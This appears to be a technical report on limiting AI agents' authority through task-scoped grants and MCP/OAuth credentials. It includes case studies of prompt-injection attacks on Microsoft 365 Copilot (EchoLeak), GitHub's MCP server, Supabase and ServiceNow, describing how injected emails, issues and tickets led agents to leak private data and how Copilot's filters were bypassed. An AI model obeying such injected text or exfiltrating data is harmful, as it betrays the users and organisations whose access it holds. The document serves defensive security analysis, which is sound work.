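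Limiting which tools an agent can see does not limit what it can do with the tools its task requires. The shop's assistant needs the refund tool to handle ticket 7731, but once it has the tool, it can use it for any customer. Surapani and colleagues describe this as a recurring weakness in deployed systems, which show the agent fewer tools but leave each one with broad powers.

Resource scope limits a tool to named objects, here the record and account of customer 4182. It is decided separately from tool exposure, and many permission systems cannot express it. For example, one of Noyan's fifteen permissions, "database_read", covers both harmless and sensitive data. A classifier cannot separate two uses that share one label, so Noyan recommends splitting the permission before trying to improve the classifier. Scope can also limit the data a tool returns, so the shop might remove internal notes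 and payment details from the record before the model reads it.

Per-call authorization checks the argument values of each call, such as the customer number and the amount, before the call runs. It can therefore refuse $500 when the grant allows only $60. Wei and Xiong formalize this with an "effect contract", κ(c), which lists everything that call c might do. An enforcement point allows the call only if κ(c) ⊆ C, where C is the set of effects in the grant. If the contract does not distinguish one recipient from another, it has to list them all, so the check refuses the call.

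From this they derive a theorem that data cannot widen authority. The text an agent reads can change the call but not the grant, which arrives separately with a signature. A changed call either stays within C or fails the check. If a grant allows a summary to go only to Alice, and injected text says "also copy Bob", the enforcement point refuses the resulting call. If the grant names both Alice and Bob, the injected text can still cause the agent to send the summary to Bob.

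The result holds only if every effect passes through an enforcement point and every contract is complete. Wei and Xiong acknowledge that they cannot guarantee complete contracts for outside services whose workings are hidden. For example, a mail tool could start forwarding copies to an analytics company while keeping the same name. Wei and Xiong also have not measured the design in operation, so the theorem shows what a correct implementation would achieve but not how close a real one could come.

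It also doesn't limit how many permitted calls an agent makes, or in what order. Zhou and Zhang describe an agent authorized to buy one item that delegates to two purchasing agents and allows each of them to buy one. Both stay within their limits, but the user ends up with two items. The remedy is a shared record in which an agent reserves part of the total before it acts. Checking the remaining amount and reserving from it must be a single indivisible step, or two agents could both claim the last item.

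Retries cause a related problem. Payment services can avoid paying twice by recognising a repeated request's identifier. After a timeout, however, an agent may rephrase the request, split it in two or switch to another tool, leaving the service with no matching identifier.

Some sequences of calls are harmful even when they stay within every cumulative limit. Reading a confidential file and sending an email may each be acceptable, but an agent that does one after the other can leak the file. Tallam describes a similar problem with several agents, in which one retrieves dataset X, another retrieves dataset Y, and a third combines them into something the user has no right to know. A rule that checks each call separately cannot catch either case, so the system needs a history of what the agents have already read.

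### Combining the organisation, the user and the task

These controls work together when an action needs approval from all of them. Let O be the set of actions on resources that the organisation allows the agent, U the set that its user may perform, and T the set that the current task requires. The agent's effective permission is

E = O ∩ U ∩ T.

Requiring several approvals is older than agents. Sandhu and colleagues described systems that allow access only if RBAC, security labels and permissions set by a file's owner all permit it. For agents, Noyan requires agreement between a role, a task classifier and a set of organisational prohibitions. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) adds limits on delegation to a company's existing rules without rewriting them. A user could, for example, let an agent edit proposals but not budgets.

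The third term, T, matters most against indirect prompt injection. Sending last year's contracts to the stranger is in both O and U but is not part of forwarding an invoice, so it falls outside T and the call fails.

The formula holds only if each restriction reaches a component that can enforce it. Suppose the shop's grant allows a $60 refund to customer 4182, but the payment service receives a token with only a general permission to issue refunds. An ordinary scope in OAuth, a common standard for access tokens, might be this broad. The service will then accept a $500 refund to anyone. Wei and Xiong show that a chain of enforcement points permits only what every point permits, but that dropping a restriction when translating permissions makes the later check looser than its designer intended. The shop can avoid this by checking the amount and customer itself before sending the call, as long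 as the agent has no other path to the payment service.

### One injected ticket under a role and under a grant

The shop from the earlier example, with invented numbers, shows how much difference the third term makes. The shop has 10,000 customers, and its support role allows reading each customer's record, adding a note, sending a message and issuing a refund of up to $500. Those four actions make 4 × 10,000 = 40,000 pairs of an action and a resource. At one refund per customer, the role exposes 10,000 × $500 = $5 million.

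For ticket 7731, the shop issues a grant that covers the same four actions, but only on customer 4182 and with a refund of up to $60. The grant contains four action-customer pairs, and a single refund puts at most $60 at risk.

Customer 4182 turns out to be an attacker. In the ticket, the attacker complains about the missing parcel, then instructs the assistant to copy other customers' records into its reply and to pay $500 to a list of other accounts the attacker controls. Assume the model obeys completely in both cases.

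| Call the assistant makes | Under the support role | Under the ticket grant |
|---|---|---|
| Read another customer's record | Allowed | Refused, wrong customer |
| Refund $500 to another account | Allowed | Refused, wrong customer |
| Refund $500 to customer 4182 | Allowed | Refused, above $60 |
| Refund $60 to customer 4182 | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refund $60 to customer 4182 again | Allowed | Refused only if the grant limits the total |

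If the attacker's list has 20 accounts, the role lets the assistant pay out $10,000 and send private records to a stranger. A longer list would cost more. A real shop would probably refuse a refund larger than the original purchase, so the $5 million is what the role permits, not a forecast of losses. The grant stops the leak of other customers' records and all the large payments, although the injected instructions still mislead the model as much as before.

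The grant still allows a $60 refund that the attacker doesn't deserve. The parcel may have arrived safely, but comparing the call with the grant can't reveal the lie, because the task requires refunding customer 4182. Only evidence about the parcel, such as the courier's delivery record, can reveal it. The $60 limit should come from the shop's own record of the order. If software took it from the ticket, the attacker could claim that the parcel had cost $500.

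The last row of the table shows why the grant needs a total as well as a limit on each call. Without a total, ten refunds of $60 would each pass the check and together cost $600. The same problem arises across tickets, because an attacker with 1,000 accounts can submit 1,000 tickets, each with its own correct grant, and collect $60,000.

A daily limit on the shop's automatic refunds, say $3,000, would contain this. The assistant could issue 50 refunds of $60 a day before someone had to review the rest, so the 1,000 tickets would take 20 days to pay out, giving the shop time to notice a pattern. But honest customers share the limit, so if an attacker uses it up each morning, those customers have to wait for a person to handle their refunds.

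### What roles are still good for

The example counts more against roles as organisations use them than against RBAC as Sandhu and colleagues defined it. In their model, permissions can range from access to a whole network to access to one field of one record, so excessive reach comes partly from which permissions organisations assign to each role. They also said that RBAC does not control sequences of operations, and expected designers to add other controls on top of it.

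The strongest argument for roles is that people can review them. Sandhu and colleagues contrast roles with Unix groups, where listing a group's members is easy but finding what the group may access can require searching the entire file system. A role should make its members and its permissions about equally easy to list. An auditor can read the shop's support role in a minute, but nobody will read a separate grant for every ticket, especially if software wrote them all. Roles also reduce administrative costs, and NIST credits its own RBAC research with saving industry $1.1 billion.

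Roles also work well as a ceiling. An administrator can set one before the agent reads anything, so injected text can't change it. If an attacker manipulates the classifier that estimates which permissions a task needs, the agent still can't exceed what its role allows. Surapani and colleagues also recommend keeping RBAC for broad entitlements and using finer methods for individual calls. Noyan's experiment found that the ceiling removes much less excess access than task permissions do, but it takes little work to maintain and fails in different circumstances.

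A limit on an agent's permissions protects more when it is tighter. An agent that inherits an employee's role can reach everything the employee can, including systems it was never meant to use. The shop could instead define a role for the assistant itself, with refunds of up to $100 and no access to the records of closed accounts, and keep each ticket's grant within that role.

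## What the protocol standards require of an agent's credentials

The online shop can limit a refund to $60 for customer 4182 only if the payment service, or a check in front of it, receives those details. When different organisations run the agent and the service, an access token usually carries them, and published standards determine what a token can express. The most important standard for agents is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which many agents use to find and call tools on servers. Its maintainers released a new version on 28 July 2026.

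A specification states what a conforming system must do, but deployed servers may do less. In MCP's documents, as in most internet standards, "MUST" marks an absolute requirement, "SHOULD" allows exceptions for good reasons, and "MAY" marks an option. Several rules that affect least privilege use only "SHOULD".

### How OAuth lends a user's authority to a program

MCP builds on OAuth, a family of standards that lets people give a program limited access to an account without giving it their password. *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization* (Dissanayaka, 2026) gives the example of a desktop assistant whose user asks for the third-quarter board presentation. The file is in a company file store that runs as an MCP server and that the assistant has never contacted. The user is the "resource owner", who can grant access to the file, and the assistant is the "client". An authorization server logs the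 user in and issues tokens, and the file store, as the "resource server", checks them.

The assistant first sends its request without a token. The file store rejects it and returns the address of a document that lists the authorization servers it trusts. The assistant opens one of these servers in the user's browser, where the user logs in and approves the access. The authorization server sends a code back through the browser, and the assistant exchanges it for an access token. The exchange also requires a secret that the assistant generated at the start, so a thief who intercepts the code can't use it. The assistant then repeats its request with the token attached, and attaches it to every later request. The user approves once, although the assistant may make hundreds of calls afterwards.

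A token's audience is the service that may accept it, and a scope is a label for a kind of access. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* specification uses "files:read" as an example of a scope. If the user may read 3,000 documents in the file store, a token with that scope lets the assistant read all of them, even though the task needs only one. The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns servers not to rely on scopes alone, so the file store should also apply its own rules to each request. But if those rules depend only on what the user may read, they also allow the assistant to read all 3,000 documents.

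A scope is only a string, so the store could define one for every document, but that would lead to something like role explosion. A few extra scopes for sensitive material are more practical. MCP lets a server vary the required scopes according to a request's arguments, so the store could require a separate scope for board papers.

OAuth's terminology can make this gap easy to miss. A client must specify a "resource" when it requests a token, but in MCP that means the address of a server, so a token for one resource can still cover every file the server holds.

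### What MCP requires, and where it is silent

Authorization is optional in MCP. Remote servers that support it SHOULD follow the authorization specification. Servers that run on the user's own machine and exchange text directly with the agent's program SHOULD NOT follow it, and should instead take credentials from their environment. A local server can therefore conform while using a long-lived key that gives access to an entire account. The rules below apply only to remote servers that use authorization.

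Under those rules, the client MUST name the intended server when it requests a token, and the server MUST reject any token that the authorization server did not issue for it. Otherwise a malicious server could take a token it received from an agent and use it at another server that trusts the same authorization server. The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* states that naming the server helps only when the authorization server supports the feature.

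A server also MUST NOT pass a client's token on to another service, a practice called token passthrough. If the file store needs an outside search service, it has to get a separate token for that service. Passthrough would let a client bypass limits that the file store enforces, such as a cap on requests per minute. It might also cause the search service to log the file store's requests as someone else's.

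The ban keeps tokens from reaching the wrong service, but it can leave a server in the position of Hardy's compiler. The file store has its own credential for the search service, which may give it access to documents the user is not allowed to see. Unless the file store checks the user's permissions before searching, the user can obtain those documents through it. The audience rules don't prevent this, because each token goes to the service it was issued for.

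When a client uses many authorization servers, a hostile server can attempt a mix-up attack, in which it tries to make the client send it an authorization code that an honest server issued. Since July, clients MUST compare the issuer named in a response with the one they expected. But including that name is only a SHOULD for servers, and the check doesn't protect against a mix-up if an honest server omits it. The Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) adds that a client must never reuse its registered credentials with a different authorization server.

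The July version also removed sessions from the protocol. A shopping server that needs to keep a basket between calls now returns an identifier, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement presents this as an advantage because a model can reason about identifiers and combine them across tools. This design also lets an attacker use injected text to instruct the model to substitute a different identifier. Servers MUST NOT accept possession of an identifier as proof of who is calling, and SHOULD tie each one to the logged-in user. Tying identifiers to users protects other people's baskets, but if the same user has two baskets, the server cannot detect that an injected instruction swapped them.

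### How permissions accumulate over a session

MCP applies least privilege by having a client start with few scopes and add more when an operation needs them. If a token lacks a required scope, the server refuses the call and identifies the missing scope. In a process called step-up authorization, the client then requests a new token from the authorization server, which may show the user another consent screen, and retries the call.

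A client's first request for access may be broad. When a server's first refusal does not specify a scope, the client SHOULD request every scope on the server's published list. That list should contain only the scopes that basic use requires, and *Security Best Practices* counts publishing every possible scope as a mistake. But if a server makes this mistake, a client that follows the rules will request every possible scope. The maintainers reason that a general-purpose client can't judge which scopes an unfamiliar server requires, so the authorization server and the user should decide.

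At each step-up, the client requests the union of the scopes it has previously requested and the ones the server has just named. If S₀ is the initial set and Cₙ is the set named in the nth refusal, then

Sₙ = Sₙ₋₁ ∪ Cₙ = S₀ ∪ C₁ ∪ … ∪ Cₙ.

The set can grow or stay the same, but it never shrinks.

*MCP Scope Step-Up Authorization*, by WunderGraph, a company that makes software for connecting services, describes a practical problem that arises when a new scope replaces the old one. An agent that can read employee records tries to change one, and the server requires the "employees:write" scope. If the client requests only that scope, its new token no longer permits reading. The next read fails, the client requests the reading scope alone, and the agent loses the ability to write. WunderGraph made the client responsible for combining scopes because a server that keeps no session can determine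 only what the current operation requires.

The weakening of least privilege becomes apparent over a working day. In this invented example, one office server provides both files and mail, and the user approves every request.

| Time | Task | Scope added | Scopes in the token | Scopes the task uses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | Summarise a report | files:read | files:read | files:read |
| 10:00 | Save a corrected copy | files:write | files:read, files:write | files:read, files:write |
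| 11:00 | Email the copy to a colleague | mail:send | files:read, files:write, mail:send | files:read, mail:send |
| 14:00 | Remove duplicate files | files:delete | All four | files:read, files:delete |
| 16:00 | Summarise a supplier's document | None | All four | files:read |

Suppose the supplier's document contains an instruction to email the contracts to an outside address. At 9:00 the server would have refused the call to send mail, and the user would probably have seen a request for mail access while the agent was summarizing. At 16:00 the call succeeds and the user sees no request. Both summaries need the same access, but the second can do far more damage because of the access the user approved in between.

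An injected instruction can also trigger a step-up authorization request. If it makes the agent attempt an operation outside the token's scopes, the server names the missing scope, and a client acting for a user SHOULD then request it. The consent screen may show the requested scope, but it won't show that injected text led to the request. If the user approves, the scope remains available for later tasks.

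The procedure combines scopes the client has *requested*, whether or not the user granted them. A user who refuses "files:delete" could therefore be asked for it again in the next request. Elsewhere, the same specification refers to previously *granted* scopes, which would avoid this. *Security Best Practices* tells clients to remember recent refusals so that they don't keep asking. It also recommends that servers name related scopes that are often useful together, to reduce the number of prompts. A token can therefore gain permissions before any task has needed them.

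These rules do not require a client to keep its permissions forever. Requesting the union of old and new scopes is only a SHOULD, an authorization server may grant less than the client requests, and access tokens SHOULD be short-lived. But many clients also receive a refresh token, which they can use to get new access tokens without asking the user again. *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* (Tabata, 2026) presents refresh tokens and retained scopes as useful for long-running agent work. That is reasonable for one long task. For a series of unrelated tasks, a client could request a new, narrow token each time, but MCP's step-up procedure has no step for dropping a scope when the task that needed it ends.

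Curity's *MCP Authorization Isn't Enough For AI Agents* argues that users who grant scopes cannot control which tools an agent calls or for how long. Curity sells authorization software and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the step-up procedure supports the point about duration.

### The attack MCP calls a confused deputy

In MCP's security documents, "confused deputy" refers to an attack on proxy servers, which connect agents to an outside service. Suppose a proxy connects several assistants to a calendar service. It identifies itself the same way for all of them, so the calendar service treats them as one client, the proxy. When Alice connects her assistant and approves access, the calendar service stores a cookie in her browser recording that she has approved the proxy.

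An attacker now registers a new client with the proxy and gives their own website as the reply address. Alice clicks a link from the attacker, which opens the calendar service's authorization page. The calendar service finds the cookie, skips the consent screen and sends a code to the proxy. The proxy then issues its own code and sends it to the attacker's website. The attacker exchanges this code for a token and can use the calendar as Alice.

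The attack works only if all the assistants share one client identity, new clients can register openly, Alice's consent is remembered, and the proxy never checks which client she approved. Another assistant can then use the approval Alice gave to the first, much as the compiler's license for the statistics file also worked on the billing file.

To prevent this attack, the proxy needs to get its own consent from Alice for each client before it contacts the calendar service. Its consent page MUST name the client, list the calendar permissions that client wants and show the address that will receive the code. The proxy has to record approvals separately for each user and client, and reject any address that differs from the registered one. MCP's July version discourages the form of open registration used in this attack. The preferred alternative is for each client to publish a document describing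 itself at a web address. Anyone with a website can publish such a document, so the proxy still needs to ask Alice about each client.

This consent check does not stop prompt injection. In the proxy attack, the attacker obtains a token that Alice never meant to issue, whereas the stranger in the invoice example never has a token. The assistant makes the injected call with its own token, which is valid in every respect, including its audience, so a server that follows every MCP rule will accept the call. Dissanayaka similarly writes of step-up that a valid grant "does not tell you the agent should have wanted it."

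Using the same name for both problems can therefore mislead readers. A company may truthfully report that its MCP proxy is safe from confused deputy attacks, in the specification's sense, while instructions in an email can still misdirect the agents that use it.

### Credentials that carry finer limits

McGuinness's *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls* describes two ways to apply narrower limits with existing standards. The agent can carry a token with narrow permissions, or the service can decide whether to allow each call as it arrives.

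Rich authorization requests put more detail into the token. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the OAuth standards, completed this extension in 2023 as RFC 9396. Instead of a scope such as "refunds:write", the shop's assistant could request:

```
"authorization_details": [{
  "type": "refund",
  "actions": ["create"],
  "identifier": "customer-4182",
  "max_amount": "60.00",
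  "currency": "USD"
}]
```

The authorization server can show these details to whoever approves the request and attach them to the token. The payment service can then refuse a refund of $500 or one to another customer. Both servers must already share a definition of what a "refund" request contains, and the payment service has to check every field. Some component must also supply the right values for each task, which researchers have tried to automate. MCP's authorization specification does not list RFC 9396 among its supporting standards. An individual proposal to the IETF by Lombardo (2025) would let a service specify missing details of this kind, as well as missing scopes, when it refuses a request.

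Token exchange, which the IETF standardized in 2020 as RFC 8693, can record who is acting for whom. Suppose the shop's assistant starts a sub-agent to check delivery records. The authorization server can exchange the existing token for one that contains:

```
{
  "sub": "employee-17",
  "aud": "delivery-records",
  "act": {
    "sub": "delivery-checker",
    "act": { "sub": "support-assistant" }
  }
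}
```

The sub-agent is acting for employee 17, and the support assistant acted before it. Logging this chain makes it possible to separate the employee's own actions from the agents', which is difficult with shared credentials. RFC 8693 requires services to base access decisions on the user and the current actor, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The authorization server decides whether the new token has fewer permissions than the old one. The chain lists only parties that the system knows about, so a customer whose ticket steers the sub-agent does not appear in it.

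Macaroons, which a group consisting mostly of Google researchers introduced in 2014, guarantee the narrowing. They are tokens to which any holder can add restrictions, called caveats, that nobody can later remove. Passing on authority in a form that can only be narrower is called attenuation. The payment service starts with a secret key K and computes a signature s₀ = HMAC(K, id), where id identifies the token. HMAC is a function that mixes a key with a message and is practically impossible to reverse. The shop's program can then add two caveats:

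s₁ = HMAC(s₀, "customer = 4182")

s₂ = HMAC(s₁, "amount ≤ $60")

It gives the assistant the token's identifier, the caveats and s₂. To remove the limit on the amount, the assistant would need s₁, which it cannot recover from s₂. The assistant can still add an expiry time by computing HMAC(s₂, "expires at 17:00") and pass the narrower token to a sub-agent without contacting the payment service. The payment service knows K, so it can repeat the calculation, confirm the final signature and check the request against every caveat.

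The guarantee depends on keeping the broader token away from the agent, since anyone who has s₀ can use it without the caveats. Every service must also be able to interpret the caveats it receives. A limit such as "one refund only" requires the payment service to keep a record of earlier refunds, because the assistant can present the same macaroon twice.

The alternative McGuinness describes is to leave the token broad and query a policy server about each call. The AuthZEN working group at the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, defines such queries, each of which has a subject, an action, a resource and a context. For the shop, these could be the assistant, "refund", customer 4182, and an amount of $60 on ticket 7731. The OpenID Foundation (2026) announced a draft that lets an MCP tool publish instructions for filling in these fields, so a gateway in front of many tools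 could check each call in the same way. In principle, the context could include the source of an argument, such as the email that supplied an address, but only if the agent's program recorded it.

A companion draft covers requests that policy cannot approve yet. In the foundation's example, an agent attempts a supplier payment above a set limit. The policy server responds that the payment needs approval, and the agent keeps a reference to the pending request. A manager approves the payment through the company's usual process. The policy server then evaluates the payment again, and the payment proceeds only if the server permits it.

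In *Least-Privilege MCP Tool Calls Need a Mission*, McGuinness objects that neither approach identifies the task. An agent preparing papers for a board meeting might read financial results on one server, draft a document on another and notify the audit committee through a third. Each server can correctly authorize its own call without any information linking it to the others. McGuinness proposes making the task an explicit object that tokens and policy checks can both refer to. Protocols could then represent the task-scoped grant that Wei and Xiong describe.

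Large organisations have also adopted a credential that spares employees a separate consent screen for each Model Context Protocol (MCP) server. Under the protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* extension, an employee logs in once through the company's identity provider, the service that handles its logins. The client sends the resulting proof of identity back to the provider, which checks company policy and returns a signed statement called an ID-JAG. MCP's *Identity assertion* documentation defines this as a statement that a particular user, through a particular client, may reach a particular MCP server. The client then exchanges the ID-JAG for an access token at that server's authorization server.

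The Model Context Protocol project declared the extension stable in June 2026. Okta was the first identity provider to support it, Anthropic added it to Claude, and Asana, Atlassian and Figma were among the first companies whose servers accepted it. The extension lets administrators set rules and withdraw access in one place. But the identity provider decides by group, role and conditions on access, so the limit on an agent is mostly the role ceiling described in the previous section. Every server that the administrator has approved for an employee connects automatically, which can give an agent more access before it has any task.

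When a company revokes access at the identity provider, the change may not take effect immediately, although it should according to the extension's documentation. In the flow described there, the client stops consulting the provider once it has an access token. The token should therefore keep working until it expires, unless the server learns of the change in some other way.

### How far the standards had got by late 2026

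The IETF finished its standards for rich authorization requests and token exchange years before the current interest in agents, but other relevant standards were still drafts. MCP's July specification requires authorization servers to implement OAuth 2.1, which it cites as a draft, and it cites another draft for the web documents in which clients describe themselves. The login company WorkOS points out that the ID-JAG also comes from an IETF draft, so an MCP extension labeled stable depends on a document that may still change.

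By June 2026, the OpenID Foundation had moved from describing the problem to drafting protocols. *New whitepaper tackles AI agent identity challenges* (2025) announced the foundation's survey of the field in October. The two AuthZEN documents became official working group drafts the following June. They are still at an early stage and need further review and tests between different companies' products. The foundation also invited companies to an event where their MCP clients, gateways and servers would have to work together securely.

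NIST was still gathering opinions when Booth and colleagues published their concept paper on 5 February 2026. Its open questions include whether an agent's identity should be permanent or last only for a task, and how an organisation should issue, update and revoke an agent's keys. Galluzzo (2026), in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, reports more than 600 formal responses. A parallel NIST request for information on agent security also drew many filings, and the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) describes a consensus among them that NIST's existing digital identity guidelines are the right foundation but incomplete for agents.

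Galluzzo, who co-wrote the concept paper, described a demonstration project as "planned" in the notice for a talk on 10 November. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, called it only "potential" on its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*. (The page uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where the paper uses "AI".) The centre had released a summary of the comments but not yet a draft description of the project.

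The Model Context Protocol (2026) roadmap, updated in August, acknowledges that MCP authorization assumes a person with a browser is present to give consent. Increasingly, though, the caller is a program in a data centre, acting for someone who isn't present or starting sub-agents that should have less authority than it does. The roadmap proposes giving these programs their own verifiable identities and using token exchange for delegation.

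It also gives priority to DPoP, which lets a client use a private key to prove that a token belongs to it. DPoP would make a stolen token useless to the thief, but it would not stop an injected call, because the agent's own program would supply the proof. The maintainers expect to work on these items over the next six to twelve months, but they describe the list as current thinking, not a firm commitment.

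## Reported attacks and accidents in real products

Protocol standards leave most decisions about an agent's permissions to whoever builds and deploys it. Six well-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 show what can happen when those permissions are too broad. Researchers demonstrated an attack in each of the first five, while in the sixth, agents took real actions that nobody had asked for.

| Case | Authority the agent used | Source of the instructions |
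|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 Copilot ("EchoLeak"), 2025 | An employee's | An outsider's email |
| GitHub MCP server, 2025 | A repository owner's | A public bug report |
| Supabase MCP server, 2025 | A database-wide credential | A customer's support message |
| ServiceNow Now Assist, 2025 | An administrator's | A low-privileged user's ticket |
| ServiceNow ("BodySnatcher"), disclosed 2026 | An impersonated administrator's | The attacker, directly |
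| UK AI Security Institute, 2026 | The institute's internet access | The assigned task, with no attacker |

### A leak with no suspicious tool call

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers employees' questions by searching their email, files, internal websites and chats. *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration* (Ravia, 2025) describes an attack on it by researchers at the security firm Aim Security. An outsider sends an employee an email, which the employee doesn't have to open. When the employee later asks Copilot a question, its search can return that email along with internal documents. Instructions in the email lead the model to pick out sensitive information and put it in the web address of an image. The employee's browser requests the image to display the answer, and the request sends the information to the attacker.

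Microsoft had a classifier to catch injected instructions, a filter to remove outside links from answers, and a list of sites from which the page could load images. The researchers got past all three. The list failed because it included a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch any address it was given. The service resembled Hardy's compiler because anyone who supplied an address could take advantage of its place on the approved list.

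Ravia compares Copilot to a Unix program that runs with its owner's privileges no matter who starts it. The comparison fits the outsider but not the employee, whose permissions covered all the documents, so checking the employee's permissions would not have stopped the leak. Removing a send-mail tool would not have helped either, because Copilot could not send email on its own (Reddy and Gujral, 2025, *EchoLeak*). The data left when the browser displayed the answer, so an enforcement point that checked only tool calls would have found only ordinary searches.

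The attack could expose anything in the model's context, including the chat history and any documents Copilot had retrieved. Limiting each search to the project the employee asked about would have confined the loss to that project's documents. Reddy and Gujral propose a stricter limit based on provenance, under which Copilot answers from internal sources unless the user explicitly asks for outside material. This would keep the attacker's email away from internal files, but Copilot might miss a relevant email from a customer or supplier.

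Reddy and Gujral also list which defences should block which steps of the attack. They expect the provenance rule to keep outside instructions away from internal data, but not to close the route through the image. Strict limits on image loading would close that route but leave the model open to manipulation. The list rests on reasoning alone, since they neither reproduced the attack nor tested the defences.

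Aim Security reported the flaw to Microsoft in January 2025, and Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, before the public disclosure in June. Ravia reports that Microsoft confirmed no customers were affected. The vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), lists exploitation as "none" and gives severity scores of 9.3 out of 10 from Microsoft and 7.5 from NIST. The scores differ mainly because Microsoft treated the attack as crossing from one security domain into another and NIST did not.

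### A public bug report and private code

GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, offers an MCP server that lets agents work with users' repositories. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) demonstrated an attack on a user who owned one public repository and several private ones. Anyone could post an issue, such as a bug report, on the public repository. The user asked Claude Desktop, running Claude 4 Opus, to look at the open issues, one of which contained instructions. The agent followed these instructions, read the private repositories, and published what it found in a pull request, a proposed code change that everyone could read. The published details included the user's salary and plans to move to South America.

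The researchers had set up the account and repositories for the test. Claude Desktop asks users to confirm each tool call by default, but the researchers noted that many people choose to always allow tool calls.

The agent acted with the owner's authority and could access every repository the credential covered, though its task concerned only one. Invariant Labs proposes allowing one repository per session. Its rule blocks any call that names a different repository from earlier calls, so it doesn't depend on detecting malicious issues. In the demonstration, the first call would have restricted the session to the public repository, and the attempt to read a private one would have failed.

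Invariant Labs' rule interferes with legitimate work across repositories, such as updating a library and the program that uses it. An issue containing injected instructions could still cause harm inside the public repository, for example by getting the agent to propose a bad change. A token limited to one repository would impose the same restriction, but Invariant Labs, which sells software to enforce its rule, considers such tokens too rigid.

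In December 2025, GitHub added two relevant controls, one of which lets users select individual tools (GitHub, 2025). Previously, they had to load whole groups. A user who only needs to read files and pull requests can now load two tools instead of 27. GitHub presents this mainly as a way to save space in the model's context, but an agent without a tool for opening pull requests would also have lacked the channel used in the demonstration.

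The other control, lockdown mode, withholds text in public repositories if its author lacks permission to change the code. This would have blocked the malicious issue, but it would also have hidden every genuine bug report filed by outsiders, even though the user had asked for the open issues.

Lockdown mode depends on its own permission check, and flaws in that check came to light in 2026. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Github/Github-Mcp-Server package* (2026), a server with several users looked up everyone's access to repositories with the credentials of the first user to log in. This was a confused deputy problem, because the server checked one user's access with another user's authority. Docker Scout's *CVE-2026-48529* reports that the server could therefore get wrong results about whether a repository was private or whether an author had permission to change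 it. A wrong result could let an outsider's instructions through to the agent. Aikido, a security firm, lists another error in the same check, which GitHub's developers corrected in version 1.0.3.

### A credential exempt from the database's rules

Supabase provides databases for applications. Its customers can use row-level security, a set of rules that limits each user to certain rows, so that a shopper can see only their own orders. The security firm General Analysis described a developer who uses an agent in the code editor Cursor to list recent support tickets. Willison (2025), in *Supabase MCP can leak your entire SQL database*, quotes the firm's finding that the agent connected with a credential called "service_role", which is exempt from all row-level rules. A customer's message could direct the agent to read private tables and copy their contents into a text field visible to the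 customer.

Willison calls this combination a "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to text from strangers, and a way to send data out. In the GitHub case, too, one server provided all three.

Supabase replied in *Defense in Depth for MCP Servers* (2025) that row-level security remains fully enforced with MCP, but acknowledged that the server in this case ran with higher privileges. The two accounts are compatible because the database applied its rules correctly, but those rules exempted the agent's credential.

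Supabase offered several settings that narrow an agent's access. One restricts the agent to a single project, which would have done little if the tickets and the private tables were in the same project. Another, read-only mode, runs queries as a database user that cannot write. It would have stopped the agent from writing the stolen data into the ticket, even if the model followed the injected instructions. Supabase now recommends this mode by default in its documentation for the server. But the agent could still read the private tables and might reveal them through some other tool.

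A credential that could read only the ticket table would have suited the task much better because it would have kept the private data out of reach. In September 2025, Supabase said it planned to add tokens with permissions for particular tools and data. In the meantime, it advised developers never to connect agents to production data, meaning the live records of real customers. It had already tried adding warnings to query results and using models to detect dangerous content, and found that these measures reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Supabase also said that no customer had reported a leak through MCP.

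### Agents with access to more powerful agents

ServiceNow sells software that companies use to manage support tickets and other internal work. Its Now Assist agents can find one another and share tasks. AppOmni, a security firm, tested one agent that categorised tickets but could not edit records, and another that could read, create and update records. A low-privileged user wrote a ticket containing instructions, and an administrator then asked the first agent to categorise it. That agent recruited the second, which copied the text of a protected ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read it.

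Both agents ran with the administrator's privileges, because Now Assist agents by default use the privileges of whoever starts the interaction. Limiting the first agent to a few tools gave little protection, since it could reach the missing ones through another agent. In Miller and Shapiro's terms, it had no permission to edit a record but had the authority to get one edited. In other tests, AppOmni got agents to give a user the administrator role and to email records to outsiders.

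ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The company confirmed that the agents were behaving as intended and clarified its documentation. Aaron Costello, who found the problem, told The Hacker News (2025) that "it's expected behavior as defined by certain default configuration options." Agents published to the same channel automatically joined the same team and were visible to one another.

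AppOmni recommends that humans supervise powerful tools and that each kind of task have its own team of agents. Separate teams would have kept the categorising agent from reaching the one that edits records. A task-scoped grant could restrict the categorising agent further, letting it read only the ticket in question and set only that ticket's category.

This case also suits David C's rule that a model should have no more privileges than the person who wrote the text it is reading. A ticket system records who wrote each ticket, so it could look up that person's permissions and refuse to open the protected ticket.

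AppOmni's next discovery in ServiceNow, known as BodySnatcher, involved no prompt injection. Several connections for outside chat programs used the same built-in secret at every customer. Anyone who had this secret could impersonate a user by supplying that person's email address, without a password or second login step. By itself, the flaw was limited because an attacker could send messages to support staff under someone else's name but could not receive the replies.

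The flaw became severe because the same connection could start AI agents. ServiceNow had shipped every customer an example agent that could create records in any table, including those that hold user accounts and roles. An attacker impersonating an administrator could have the agent create a new account and give that account the administrator role. This worked even if the customer didn't use the agent, as long as it was active.

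Because the attacker appeared to be an administrator, a check on the user's permissions would have approved each step. A limit on the agent itself would still have applied. An example agent that could only create support tickets could not have created an administrator account.

ServiceNow fixed the flaw within a week of AppOmni's report in October 2025 and removed the agent. GCVE's *CVE-2025-12420* classifies it as execution with unnecessary privileges. When the details became public in January 2026, The Hacker News (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

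### Readers who lack the agent's permission

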